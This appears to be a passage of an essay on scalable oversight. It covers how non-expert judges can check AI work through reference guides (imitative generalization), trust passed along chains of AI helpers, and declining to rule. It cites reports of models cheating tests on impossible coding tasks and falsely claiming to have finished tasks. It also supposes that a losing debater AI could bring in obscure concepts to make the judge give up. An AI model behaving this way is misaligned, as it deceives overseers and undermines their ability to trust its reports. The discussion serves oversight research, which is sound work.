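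International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that experts often need months or years to review a major result. Even at two weeks per manuscript, one person would need almost 28 years to review all 722. The AI used about as much computing for an average result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Lean proofs for every result would save reviewers much of this work, but people would still have to understand hundreds of statements and check that each one answered the original question.

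### A reference work instead of lessons

An AI could write a reference work for the judge to consult, the way people consult dictionaries and manuals without memorizing them. Paul Christiano proposed a version of this in 2020 under the name "learning the prior", which AI safety researchers now usually call imitative generalization.

In the example of the chest scans, the AI would write a guide to telling tumours from harmless shadows. People with no medical training would use the guide on scans with known diagnoses, and the AI would keep revising it to raise the score

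$$\log P(z) + \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, z).$$

Here $z$ is the guide, and $P(z)$ is how plausible people find it before they see how well it works. The other terms measure how much probability people using the guide give to the correct diagnosis $y_i$ for each scan $x_i$. People would then use the best guide on new scans, and a model could learn to imitate their answers so that they wouldn't have to look at every scan.

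The plausibility term is meant to exclude guides that work for the wrong reason. Suppose all the known tumour scans came from a hospital that prints a small star in the corner. A guide that told people to look for the star would get every known case right and fail everywhere else. Anyone can judge that guide implausible, because a printed star doesn't cause cancer. But if the guide relied on an unfamiliar physical effect, people would have to learn some physics before they could judge its plausibility, so the prerequisite chain would return.

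Looking things up also takes time when the entries depend on one another. In the ten-level example, a judge who looked up one top-level concept and everything it depends on would have to read 28 entries and keep track of how they fit together. A guide written and tested for one kind of question would probably still help more than the web searches that Recchia's freelancers relied on.

A guide to a whole science would be too long for anyone to read, so a second AI might have to answer questions about it, and the judge would have to trust those answers or use debate to check them. People could also put too much confidence in a guide whose entries share a mistaken assumption, because ten such entries may look like ten separate reasons to believe something when they are only one. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same worry about AI research and note that it came up in connection with Christiano's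 proposal.

### Help from AI systems that people already trust

A judge could ask another AI to check the parts they can't follow. The usual reason to trust this second AI is that it has done well on questions whose answers people could check. That is good evidence about similar questions, but weaker evidence about questions people can't check, because the AI may behave differently on those.

Bowkis and colleagues give examples of behaviour changing when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. A good record on ordinary tasks might not have revealed either problem.

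Some researchers hope to pass trust along a series of AI systems. People would carefully check a fairly weak system, which would help them check a slightly stronger one, and so on. Keeping each step small should make each check easier, but a mistake at any step affects all the later ones. If each check had a 2% chance of approving an unsafe system, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten checks would be about 18%. People would also become less able to notice such a mistake as the systems improved.

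Even if the helper comes from a different developer, the judge may not know which AI to believe. The Information Age article describes asking an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results among the 722 manuscripts. The model called the result "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't read the proof learns only that two AI systems disagree.

The judge needs to trust the helper less if the helper produces something easy to check. A counterexample is ideal, because the judge can test it whatever its source. The $x = 0$ that shows the factorisation is wrong would be just as convincing if a dishonest AI had suggested it.

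### Declining to rule

If none of this works, the judge can decline to rule. But knowing when to do so is hard, since even confident judges in Carro's experiments were sometimes wrong.

A protocol could use the question, rather than the judge's confidence, to decide when to report that it is uncertain. The developer would first test judges on questions with known answers and measure how their accuracy changed with the subject and the number of prerequisites they lacked. The protocol would then report uncertainty whenever a new question was too different from those the judges had answered well.

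Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are within the tested range, and judges get 95% of those right but only 60% of the other 400. If they rule on every question, they make 190 mistakes. If they decline the 400, they make 30 mistakes but lose 240 correct rulings. Declining is worthwhile when judges are deciding whether to release a dangerous AI, but probably not when they are recommending films.

Learning where a theory stops working can take much less time than learning the theory that replaces it. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is accurate to within 1% at a tenth of the speed of light, but at 99% of the speed of light, the true value is about twelve times what the formula gives. A judge who knows only Newton's physics can learn in a minute that it fails at very high speeds, and can then decline a question about a fast particle without studying relativity. The AIs in a debate could argue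 about whether a question falls within a theory's limits, which should be easier than teaching the judge the theory that applies outside them.

Some questions will seem to be within the range when they aren't. The false proof in six dimensions differs from the true one by a single number, and a judge who had done well in seven dimensions might see no reason to decline. An AI that was losing a debate could also bring in a difficult concept to force the judge to give up. To discourage this, the protocol could require whoever introduces a concept to show that the argument needs it.

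Declining to rule is fairly harmless when the question can safely wait, as a mathematical conjecture can. But a patient may need a diagnosis today, and then declining has the same effect as deciding against treatment. A developer that uses an AI's advice only on questions its judges understand may also lose to a competitor that uses all of it. The advice it doesn't use will often be the most valuable, because it depends on ideas that people don't yet have.
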